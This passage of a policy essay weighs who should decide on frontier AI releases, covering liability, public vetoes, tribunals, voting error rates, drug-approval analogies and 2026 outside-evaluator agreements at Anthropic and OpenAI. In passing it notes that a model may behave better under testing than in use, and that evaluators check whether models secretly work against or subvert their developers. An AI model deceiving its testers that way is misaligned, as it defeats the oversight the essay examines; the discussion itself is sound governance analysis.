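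A right to refuse a release wouldn't have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI hadn't released the models involved. This is a serious problem for using the Hugging Face case to argue for a say in releases. The first premise is about exposing people to harm, which a company can do while it is still testing a model. If the argument works at all, it supports giving affected people a say from the first test in which a model could reach other people's computers, at least for the most dangerous models.

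Lawsuits over released products bear more directly on a right to decide on release. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida filed the suit on 1 June, named Altman personally as a defendant, and sought damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states have sued over the chatbot's alleged harm to children and adults, including claims that it coached people to kill themselves. If those claims are true, a reviewer who had seen the internal warnings might have insisted on safeguards before release.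 But the reviewer might also have missed the danger, since some harms only become clear once many people use a product.

California's request for court orders goes beyond a normal outcome rule. An order barring OpenAI from running certain tests until it installed particular controls would restrict its future decisions, much as a regulator's conditions would. Unlike a regulator, California had to wait until it could allege a violation, and it still has to win the case.

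### From protection to a say

Even if later remedies sometimes fail, prior review may fail too. Shavell's point about knowledge is especially relevant here, because officials must judge a model that its developer may not fully understand. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the regulation encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. They also cite research showing that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risks. The prospect of liability can therefore protect people in advance by affecting what operators must do to get insurance and loans.

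But insurers only care about losses they might have to cover, so they have little reason to worry about catastrophic losses above the cap. Fukushima is a warning about how to run a safety review, and it gives no reason to think that paying the victims afterwards would have been enough. Shavell himself thought liability and regulation often work best together. The fourth premise is true if it means only that some releases need a check beforehand in addition to liability.

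The fifth premise is the weakest. Experts could write a safety standard and enforce it without consulting anyone at risk. Residents of a block of flats don't vote on each other's wiring, and would probably be less safe if they did. The same may be true of AI releases. If protection is all that matters, the water company should want the most competent reviewer, whoever that is.

An electrician can say how often a type of wiring causes fires, but not how many fires are acceptable to save a given amount of money. Legislators, or officials who answer to them, decide that for everyone when they set the electrical code, so the residents of a block of flats have an indirect say. Releasing an AI system involves the same kind of judgement when it trades faster medical discovery against a higher chance that a water supply fails. If only the developer makes that judgement, the people at risk don't have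 even an indirect say.

Collective authorisation of this kind can replace individual consent if it is fair. The body that gives it must represent the people who bear the risk, know what the developer knows about the danger, and be free to refuse. A majority vote isn't enough, because people who gain a little can outnumber people who lose a lot, as they did in the earlier example, where each person had one vote and full release won 70 to 30. Hansson's condition that the system must work to each person's advantage would rule out that result, so it should limit what a majority may approve.

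In *Informed Consent out of Context* (2006), Hansson also argues that informed consent suits a patient deciding about an operation but not a decision that affects a whole group. Each member would get a veto, and people could only accept or reject a plan that someone else had prepared. The residents of a town may want a version of the release that the developer never considered, such as one that gives the town's public utilities access first. A body acting for them would do more good if it could set conditions than if it could only answer yes or no.

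A legislature could set rules in advance about which dangers are unacceptable, rather than vote on every release. It could have a regulator apply the rules, and revise them if they prove too strict or too lax. People at risk would then have a say in the rules, and the regulator would have the power to stop a release that broke them.

### The argument from unaccountable power

Suppose that OpenAI and its rivals made excellent decisions and never harmed anyone. People might still object that a few executives were deciding such things for everybody. This second argument doesn't rely on risk:

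1. A few companies make release decisions that change the options other people have.
2. Those people can neither control these decisions nor effectively contest them.
3. Power of this kind is objectionable even if the companies use it well.
4. So those people should have some control over the decisions.

A critic could answer the first premise by pointing out that every business changes other people's options, even a baker who closes early. In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar counts the ability to significantly affect people's interests and options as power over them, though he mostly discusses how people use AI to exercise such power, for example by deciding what others see online. A baker has very little of this power, because customers can go to other bakers. Anthropic had much more when it chose a few dozen companies to test Mythos Preview, since those it didn't choose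 had no comparable tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

The second premise overstates the companies' independence. People can contest a release decision, but only slowly and usually after it has taken effect. Customers can leave, employees can object and states can sue, as California did. But customers can only move between a handful of developers, and people who never used the system can't put pressure on a company by leaving. Suing takes months and a great deal of information, most of which the companies hold.

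The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known defence of the third premise. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master may go for years without an unwelcome order, but is still unfree, because that depends on the master's goodwill.

A developer doesn't obviously dominate anyone in this way. OpenAI can't give orders to the water company's customers, and putting them at risk isn't the same as interfering in their choices. Pettit's account is a much better fit for businesses that have built their work around a hosted model. The developer can change the terms or withdraw the model whenever it likes, and these businesses have to hope it won't. So users may have the strongest complaint about domination, while people who don't use the system have the strongest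 complaint about risk.

Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), explains the objection to unequal power as a claim against being anyone's social inferior. A worker whose boss can dismiss her at will has this complaint, even if the boss is pleasant. Kolodny thinks the inequality matters less if people can easily escape it or it affects only a small part of their lives. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has almost no complaint, while a hospital that can't work without one developer's system has a stronger one. People probably don't stand in any social relation to a distant company that merely endangers them, so Kolodny's argument adds little to the water company's case.

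Lazar asks three questions about power: what people use it for, how they use it, and who is entitled to hold it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was unsatisfactory because it left the third question open. OpenAI seems to have decided well, but that doesn't show that it was the right body to decide, just as reaching a fair verdict wouldn't entitle a passer-by to act as a judge.

Another reply accepts all this but proposes breaking up the power instead of sharing control over it. Altman and Pachocki argue along similar lines when they defend wide release as a way to keep AI from serving only a few. If many developers published the weights of equally good models, no single company could decide who got access. But nobody could then withdraw the models or keep them from criminals. A policy that reduces one company's power can therefore increase the risk to everyone else. Anyone who argues from both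 imposed risk and unaccountable power has to accept that the two arguments sometimes support opposite decisions about the same release.

### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

His first objection is that the call is weakly grounded because there is no real need for legitimation. A state needs a democratic mandate because it forces everyone to obey its laws. Most companies that develop a product don't force anyone to do anything, and we don't usually demand a vote on what they make. If large effects were enough to require a mandate, we would need public votes on new medicines, films and mortgage rates.

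He also thinks wider participation would be redundant because democracies already have legislatures, courts and agencies that can regulate AI. A separate assembly for AI would duplicate their work, and it would be unclear which body prevailed if they disagreed.

The third objection is that participation takes a lot of resources, which creates injustices. Someone with two jobs and small children can't spend four evenings reading safety reports. Meetings would attract people with time, education and strong opinions, or people whose employers paid them to attend. Those attending could be less representative of the public than voters in an ordinary election, while appearing to speak for it.

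Himmelreich's fourth objection is that the approach is morally short-sighted and would create moral problems of its own. Participants may focus on the harms people are talking about and overlook others. A panel that met just after the Hugging Face attack would probably have discussed rogue agents at length and hardly mentioned patients waiting for a better diagnostic tool.

Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. If a system treats a minority badly, a vote may only confirm that the majority doesn't mind. Members of the minority would be better off with an enforceable law against discrimination. He concludes that we should make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding participation.

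This is a strong case against public meetings or referendums on individual models. The points about time and representation are especially convincing because, as in the earlier example, much depends on technical estimates that few people can check. His first objection is less convincing for a release that could cause severe harm. The developer doesn't command anyone, but it decides how much danger other people will live with, and they can't opt out. We let companies choose which films to make, but we don't let them impose this kind of danger by choosing how much lead to put in the drinking water.

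Existing institutions would make new rights redundant only if they could act in time. California relied on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, which it could use only after something had gone wrong. NPR notes that the agreement large AI companies signed with the White House is nonbinding. These limits are a reason to give public institutions the power they lack, which Himmelreich could accept. His positive proposal is compatible with a regulator that can refuse a release, as long as the regulator answers to the public. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether people at risk should also take part directly, and he seems mostly right about that.

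### A right to contest instead of a right to decide

In *Republicanism*, Pettit argues that power stops being arbitrary if people can effectively contest it, even if they haven't consented to each exercise of it. He later compared citizens to authors, who help write the laws by electing a government, and to editors, who can challenge particular decisions afterwards. If he is right, the argument from unaccountable power doesn't reach its fourth premise. A business that could call Anthropic before an independent tribunal to justify withdrawing a model would not need a share in the original decision.

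A right to challenge decisions before a tribunal works well when the developer can undo them. Someone could contest an unfair refusal of access, or challenge the withdrawal of a hosted model and have it restored a week later. The tribunal would need the power to change the result, because a body that could only ask for reasons would leave the developer as free as before. Challengers would also need evidence. ITPro reports that the assessors OpenAI has admitted to its laboratories will receive training data, source code and monitoring records, and expects reports from them. Without published findings of that kind, most outsiders wouldn't know what to contest.

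Contesting a release is useless once the developer has published the weights, so the challenge has to come first and the developer has to wait for a ruling. For example, a developer might have to announce its plan 30 days ahead and, if someone raises a credible challenge, hold the release until a tribunal has ruled. The challenger and the tribunal would then share a right to decide that neither holds alone, as an applicant and a court do. A right to contest is therefore an alternative to a right to decide when a release is reversible, but it protects people from an irreversible release only if it is part of the decision.

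If every complaint paused a release, rivals and cranks could easily cause delays. The tribunal could dismiss weak challenges within a few days and require applicants to show some evidence of serious harm. That would shut out some people who have good complaints but no evidence, which is another reason to make the developer disclose its test results first.

### Governments with the same power

Moving the decision to a government may only replace one unaccountable power with another. Pettit calls private domination *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*, and thinks people are unfree under either. Unlike a company, a government can fine or imprison people who disobey it, and it can stop a release to protect a favoured firm or punish a critic. A sudden order can also cut off innocent users, as happened when Fable 5 became unavailable.

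Governments have interests in AI too. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 per cent of the national total, with half of the state's share linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. An official deciding on an OpenAI release would know what a refusal might cost the state. California nevertheless sued OpenAI, so this conflict of interest evidently doesn't always stop the state from acting against an AI company.

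A government that faces real elections and independent courts is still easier to hold to account than a company, because voters can remove it and judges can overturn orders that go beyond the law. These protections depend on how the law defines the power to stop a release. A minister who may use it "in the national interest" can do almost anything. Requiring the minister to identify a particular severe danger, publish the reasons and let a court review them leaves much less room for favouritism. The order should also expire after a fixed time unless the government renews it. People in other countries can't vote the government out, so none of these measures helps them.

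### Public refusal, contestation and individual vetoes

The argument from imposed risk supports a public body's right to refuse a release, delay it, or set conditions on it. This right should cover dangers that later remedies cannot adequately address, such as mass deaths, and it should apply before public release if testing already puts outsiders at risk. The body must be accountable to the people at risk. If the worst likely result of a release is a loss that victims can prove and the developer can pay for, the argument gives no reason to go beyond liability.

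The argument from unaccountable power supports a right to contest a decision before an independent body that can change it. This right covers some cases that involve no danger, such as a refusal of access or the sudden loss of a service. The argument supports a share in the original decision only if contesting it later would be too late.

An individual veto makes sense when a developer can leave out anyone who refuses. For example, OpenAI should need Hugging Face's permission before it tests a model on that company's servers. But a developer can't leave one person out of the effects of a public release. The argument from imposed risk supports a veto over public releases only if nobody may be put at risk without their consent, and that rule would forbid driving. The argument from unaccountable power supports one only if nobody may be subject to a decision they can't personally stop. A veto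 would break that rule, because one person could block a release that everyone else wanted and the others couldn't stop them.

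## Wrong decisions, delay and the number of vetoes

A public body with the power to refuse or delay releases would sometimes make mistakes. It could allow a harmful system or keep a beneficial one from people who need it. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), the political scientists Carpenter and Ting call the release of a bad product a Type I error and the rejection of a good one a Type II error. They also count a long delay to a good product as a Type II error.

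Drug approval offers examples of harm from both wrong decisions and delay, although the numbers are rough. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial in which patients who took it had heart attacks and strokes at twice the rate of the control group. David Graham, an epidemiologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), linked the drug to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. William Wardell, a critic of the FDA, estimated that the late introduction of alprenolol, a drug for angina and high blood pressure, caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find this plausible, but point out that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted his estimate.

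These figures can't show whether the FDA was too strict or too lax overall. But Merck could at least count the heart attacks in its trial, whereas nobody can identify the patients an unapproved drug would have saved. This probably makes regulators more afraid of approving a bad product than of delaying a good one.

### Five judges and one system

The number of people who can make a decision affects how often each error happens, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do so. He thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

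Suppose five developers have each built an equally good flaw-finding system and must decide whether to publish the weights. Each wants to publish only if that would benefit the world. The true value of publishing is V, and each developer's estimate is V plus an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, a developer publishes by mistake only if its error is greater than 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability p of this is 15.9 per cent.

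The chance that at least one of N developers makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five developers it's about 58 per cent. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and is more likely to be badly wrong when there are more developers. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Vetoes create the reverse problem, because one mistaken party can block a good release. Suppose V is +1, so the system would do good, but its release needs the consent of a safety committee, an auditor, a regulator, a panel of affected people and a foreign government. If each is wrong 15.9 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one refuses is again about 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses.

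A majority vote does much better than either arrangement.

| Rule | Harmful system released (V = −1) | Beneficial system withheld (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any one of five may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five must agree | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Many people would give a harm more weight than an equally large benefit. If harmful and beneficial systems are equally common, requiring four of the five votes is better than requiring three only for someone who gives the harm more than about five times the weight of the benefit. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only for someone who gives the harm about 150 times the weight. Giving harm that much weight is absurd for most releases, but not for a system that could help someone cause mass deaths.

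Giving one more body a veto, a tempting response to an accident, makes harmful releases less likely but also blocks more beneficial systems. Going from one veto to two reduces the chance of releasing the harmful system from 15.9 to 2.5 per cent and raises the chance of withholding the beneficial one from 15.9 to 29 per cent. A third veto lowers the chance of a harmful release by only about two more percentage points but raises the chance of withholding the beneficial system by eleven. Each additional veto prevents fewer bad releases than the last, while the number of extra good systems it blocks falls much more slowly.

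Bostrom and colleagues also suggest ways for developers to avoid the curse without any new authority. Developers can share their evidence, or hold a vote and respect the result. If they can't communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. When good and bad proposals are equally likely, the best threshold for the estimated benefit is 0.54 with two developers and 1 with four, instead of zero.

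If only those able to release such a system can vote, the vote leaves out any company that thought the system too dangerous to build, which may skew the result. It also leaves out the millions of people whom the release would affect. Bostrom and colleagues mention both problems but do not resolve them. They also consider excluding anyone who intends to release the system regardless of the result, since it would be unfair for such a participant to bind the others.

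Critics object that unilateral action has often been good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. But they suggest that we may remember unilateral action's successes better than its failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have held people back too much in the past.

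The reply is fairly convincing for AI releases, because the pressure there is mostly to publish. A developer earns money from a release, whereas Ellsberg risked prison. The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. If commercial interest instead raised each developer's estimate by one standard deviation, each would misjudge the harmful system half the time, and the chance that at least one of the five would publish it would be 97 per cent. A majority vote among them would also be wrong half the time.

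### When all five judges rely on the same tests

The majority's low error rate depends on the judges making mistakes independently. If all five believe the developer's own test report, they reach the same decision, and the error rate is 15.9 per cent under every rule in the table.

In practice, judges share some of their evidence and interpret it differently. Suppose the developer's tests miss the danger in one out of ten harmful systems, so everyone approves those systems. For the rest, the judges make independent mistakes as before. A majority vote would then release 12.8 per cent of harmful systems. Requiring unanimity would lower this to just over 10 per cent, but adding more vetoes could not lower it below 10 per cent, because all the judges have read the same mistaken report. The extra vetoes would still block beneficial systems.

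Adding one body that runs its own tests would help more. If that body could veto a release and made independent mistakes 15.9 per cent of the time, the share of harmful systems released would fall from 12.8 to 2 per cent, but the share of beneficial systems withheld would rise from 3.1 to 18.5 per cent. Giving the new test results to the existing judges may therefore be better than giving the tester a veto.

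Several testers can make the same mistake, even if none of them depends on the developer for access or money. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. They also mention the concern that a model may behave better during tests than in use. If it does, every tester may get the same reassuring result.

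### Who pays for the evidence and when testing stops

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed to the next stage, such as selling it. A regulator with this veto can also demand better tests. The FDA acquired this power gradually. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. Congress strengthened the agency's control over drug testing in 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad.

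In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), the economists Henry and Ottaviani analyse who should control the approval decision when one side pays for the evidence. In their model, a firm pays for all the tests and earns the same from approval whether its product is good or bad. A reviewer gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both the firm and the reviewer see every test result.

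Suppose approval is worth 2 to the reviewer if a system is safe and −8 if it's harmful. The reviewer breaks even when the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, because 0.8 × 2 equals 0.2 × 8. If the reviewer must say yes or no to a single application and can't ask for more tests, the firm stops testing and applies as soon as the evidence puts the chance of safety at 80 per cent, because further tests could only turn a yes into a no.

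If testing costs nothing and takes no time, the firm keeps testing until it is either 80 per cent sure that the system is safe or certain that it is harmful. If 50 out of 100 systems are safe, all 50 get approval, and so do 12 or 13 of the harmful ones, because one in five approved systems is harmful. A reviewer who could insist on more tests would catch all the harmful ones.

When testing is expensive, a stricter reviewer also keeps some safe systems from being released. A firm with a safe system may get some unlucky early results and give up, because the remaining tests would cost more than its chance of approval is worth. A higher standard makes it give up sooner. The regulator's record of refusals doesn't include these systems, because the firm never applies.

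Henry and Ottaviani find that a reviewer and the firm it reviews both do better when the reviewer commits to a standard in advance than when it decides each time whether the evidence is sufficient. The reviewer would commit to a more lenient standard, because it wants firms to keep testing. This is a good argument for publishing release conditions before developers start testing.

Henry and Ottaviani's most surprising result is that if testing or delay is costly enough, society does better when the firm chooses how much evidence to present and the reviewer has to decide on that basis. But in that version of the model, someone other than the firm still has a choice. They compare it to the early drug market, where doctors and patients could refuse a medicine they didn't trust. The water company can't refuse the effects of a release. The result is therefore a reason not to demand endless tests,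 but it doesn't support a developer's right to decide alone.

In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm also knows something about its product that the regulator doesn't, so the regulator can learn from the firm's decision to apply. If applying is expensive, only a confident firm will apply. The regulator then trusts applications more and approves more of them, including more bad ones. It can deter applications for the worst products but often can't identify products just below its standard, so approved products are frequently only just good enough.

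The cost of testing also affects which firms' products lead to errors. When a product has had little testing, bad approvals are more likely if the firm can test cheaply, as the largest firms usually can. After long testing, bad approvals are more likely if the firm has high testing costs. Carpenter and Ting checked these predictions against 25 years of FDA decisions about new drugs and found consistent support for the less intuitive prediction that, under certain conditions, larger firms' products lead to fewer errors.

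Approval may also influence buyers. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, examine whether approval rules change what consumers believe about the products on the market. Approval could help a hospital that can't test an AI system itself. It could also mislead the hospital if officials tested only whether the system would help with cyberattacks, and the hospital took their approval to mean that the system's medical advice was reliable.

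### Whether drug approval can be a model for AI

Carpenter and Ezell are sceptical about simply copying the FDA. A drug is a particular molecule, and a known company has to register it before testing it on people. An AI model's behaviour can change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, so it's unclear when it becomes a new product that needs approval. The firm that deploys a model also may not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly.

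Unlike an unapproved drug sitting on a shelf, an unreleased model may be dangerous, because someone could steal its weights. An approval procedure that applied only to public release would miss this danger, just as it would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face.

The evidence is also much poorer than for drugs. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, and a trial can compare how often it occurs among thousands of patients. No comparable data exist on AI catastrophes, and nobody may have thought of some of the possible harms. Regulators would have far fewer people to watch AI firms. US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell note that nothing similar exists for AI developers.

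Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to approval regulation are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't think these obstacles make it impossible. The FDA's procedures took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules on reporting and registration could teach regulators what they need to know. But they acknowledge that learning from experience may not be good enough if an early mistake is catastrophic.

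These doubts apply most strongly to a regulator that certifies systems as safe. A regulator that refuses a release because of a specific danger needs much less evidence. If tests show that a system can break into a common type of pump controller, officials don't need decades of statistics to make the developer wait until utilities have repaired the controllers.

### Incompetent or slow reviewers

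Officials will usually understand a new model less well than the people who built it. The best answer is panels of outside experts who can run their own tests and whose votes count separately. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when a group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

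But those scientists were restraining themselves, whereas an AI panel would have to restrain a company that disagreed with it. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for its developer or a rival. A panel could exclude them from the vote and still question them about the evidence. The voters would have less expertise, but they would be less likely to share the developer's mistakes.

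Delay is a more serious objection because even a correct approval can come too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licences for releasing and possibly for developing frontier models, and warns that regulation could stifle innovation or fail to keep up with AI. Adding reviewers can also lengthen the delay. If four bodies each need 30 days, reviewing a release takes 120 days when they work one after another, but only 30 when they work at the same time.

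If a release goes ahead by default when a deadline passes, a reviewer can't block it by doing nothing. This is reasonable when the developer will host the system and can still withdraw it. For published weights, the default should be a hold. The clock should start only when the developer has submitted all the required evidence. Otherwise the developer could submit part of it and wait for the deadline to pass.

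A deadline can also make a reviewer approve something it hasn't understood. Regulators can try to solve this by approving a product early and requiring further studies afterwards, but the record for drugs is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31 per cent.

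The FDA has also saved time by accepting indirect measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether patients live longer. Tests of AI capabilities are similarly indirect, because they measure what a model can do in a laboratory and not what people will do with it. Early approval of a hosted system should therefore expire unless the developer reports how people are using it, though this wouldn't work for published weights.

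### Hold-outs, incumbents and rivals

A body with a veto can sell its consent. Suppose a release is worth 100 to a developer, five bodies must all agree, and each demands 25. The total is 125, so the developer gives up, even if a lower price would have left everyone better off. If only three of the five must agree, the developer can pay 75 and go ahead, and a body that asks for too much gets nothing.

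Majority rule limits hold-outs, but the developer could buy the three cheapest votes and leave the other two groups to bear the risk. The law should therefore forbid payments to those who decide. Compensation should go to the people at risk, at rates fixed before the developer applies. Henry and Ottaviani's analysis also supports fixing payments early. If the reviewer can set the price when the firm applies, the firm expects to lose all its profit and has no reason to test its product.

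Large companies could also capture the regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's. They can lobby for rules that require expensive tests, which they can afford and newcomers can't. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best when a few large firms dominate an industry, because regulators can then observe them all. If so, the market concentration that helps approval regulation work also makes capture easier.

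A regulator that favours large firms isn't necessarily corrupt. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) examines how a regulator that learns from experience and responds to political pressure might favour them without being captured. Quicker approval for larger firms may occasionally be justified if their products sometimes lead to fewer errors, as Carpenter and Ting found.

The usual remedy is to hold every applicant to the same published standard and to publish the reasons for each decision. A small developer then knows what it must show, and outsiders can notice if a large one gets approval with weaker evidence. The regulator should keep the test questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass them. A published standard is less effective against companies that help write it, so their smaller competitors and the people at risk should be able to challenge it as well.

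The hardest objection to answer is that the law may not bind rivals. In the example of five developers with the same harmful system, a perfect veto over one of them would only reduce the chance of release from 58 to 50 per cent, because the other four could still publish. That would do little for the water company. Covering every developer matters more than the quality of any one review. If all five needed approval from one regulator, even one as fallible as they are, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent.

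A country can impose such a rule on every developer that sells there, but it can't easily stop a foreign company from publishing weights. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws only move the unilateralist's curse from developers to countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers may move their laboratories to countries where complying with the rules costs less. They think common rules matter more for AI than for drugs because AI's harms can spread more easily.

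Coordinated rules would solve most of this problem if countries could agree on them and check that others complied. Training a frontier model has so far required large data centres, which could help regulators detect an undeclared project. Countries also sometimes raise their standards instead of competing to lower them. Europe used to approve drugs on weaker evidence than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard. Many observers now consider Europe stricter. That change took decades, however, whereas a rival could publish a model's weights next month.

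## Whether auditors should be able to block a release

An outside auditor may be the only party besides the developer that sees the test results before a release. This makes auditors obvious candidates for a veto, but it may also make a veto less necessary, because whoever has the information about a decision often controls it.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how this happens in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the decision. In their model, a principal (such as a company's owner) has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent (such as a manager) can recommend one. The projects look the same to anyone who hasn't studied them, and some are so bad that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing.

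The principal has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the agent has probability e. If the principal learns this, they choose the project they prefer. If only the agent does, the agent recommends their own favourite, and the principal accepts it as long as the two have similar enough interests that accepting is better on average than doing nothing. The agent therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal could always refuse. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the agent is in control 72 per cent of the time.

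An auditor who can veto releases but can't see the developer's evidence can't tell which ones to block. Suppose it must rule on 100 releases and knows only that 80 are safe and benefit the public by 3 units each, while 20 are dangerous and harm the public by 8 units each. Approving all of them brings a net benefit of 240 − 160 = 80, and refusing all of them brings nothing, so the auditor would approve everything and the developer would in effect decide what is released. If 30 were dangerous, approving everything would bring 210 − 240 = −30, so the auditor would refuse everything, including the 70 safe releases.

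Suppose the auditor gets enough access to recognise half of the 30 dangerous releases. It refuses those 15 and approves the rest, for a net benefit of 210 − 120 = 90. Developers also gain, because their safe releases can go ahead. A veto therefore gives developers a reason to open their files to an auditor that would otherwise block their releases, but not to one that would otherwise approve them.

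Access can also give an auditor some authority without a veto. In the earlier liability example, a full release of the flaw-finding system was worth 10 − 8p to the developer and a limited release was worth 6. Here p was the chance that victims would sue successfully. If p is 0.3, the developer expects 7.6 from a full release and chooses it. Now suppose an auditor is about to publish a warning that criminals could use the system against water pumps. Victims could then prove that the developer knew of the danger. If this raises p to 0.6, a full release is worth only 5.2, and the developer limits the release. The warning won't have this effect if the developer can redact it or it appears too late.

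Even an auditor with good access depends partly on the developer. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly know. It argues that outside evaluators can partly make up for this by specialising in such deception and studying it at several companies.

Aghion and Tirole also found that close supervision gives an agent less reason to look for good projects, because the agent expects the principal to overrule them. Similarly, a developer might put less work into designing a safe limited release if it expected an auditor to impose a plan of its own. This is less of a problem if the auditor can only reject plans, because the developer then has to find an acceptable one before it can release anything.

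### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They worried that evaluators working inside the companies could take trade secrets to rivals.

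Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that when details of the architecture really matter, Anthropic will generally try to share them after an internal review. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

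Anthropic gave up any right to block what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval.

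On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it presented as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI checking four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training.

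| Assessor | Scope | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, with methods chosen by METR | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims | OpenAI selects the staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One agreed training run, within which METR sets priorities | Depends on the agreed access | Subject to redactions |
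| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the researchers | Subject to redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI, with some public findings |

None of these terms lets an assessor rule out a full release, a limited release or a hold. Assessors can only make each option more or less attractive to the developer through what they report.

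Apollo's publication terms are better than the table suggests. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

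### OpenAI's September pledge

Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

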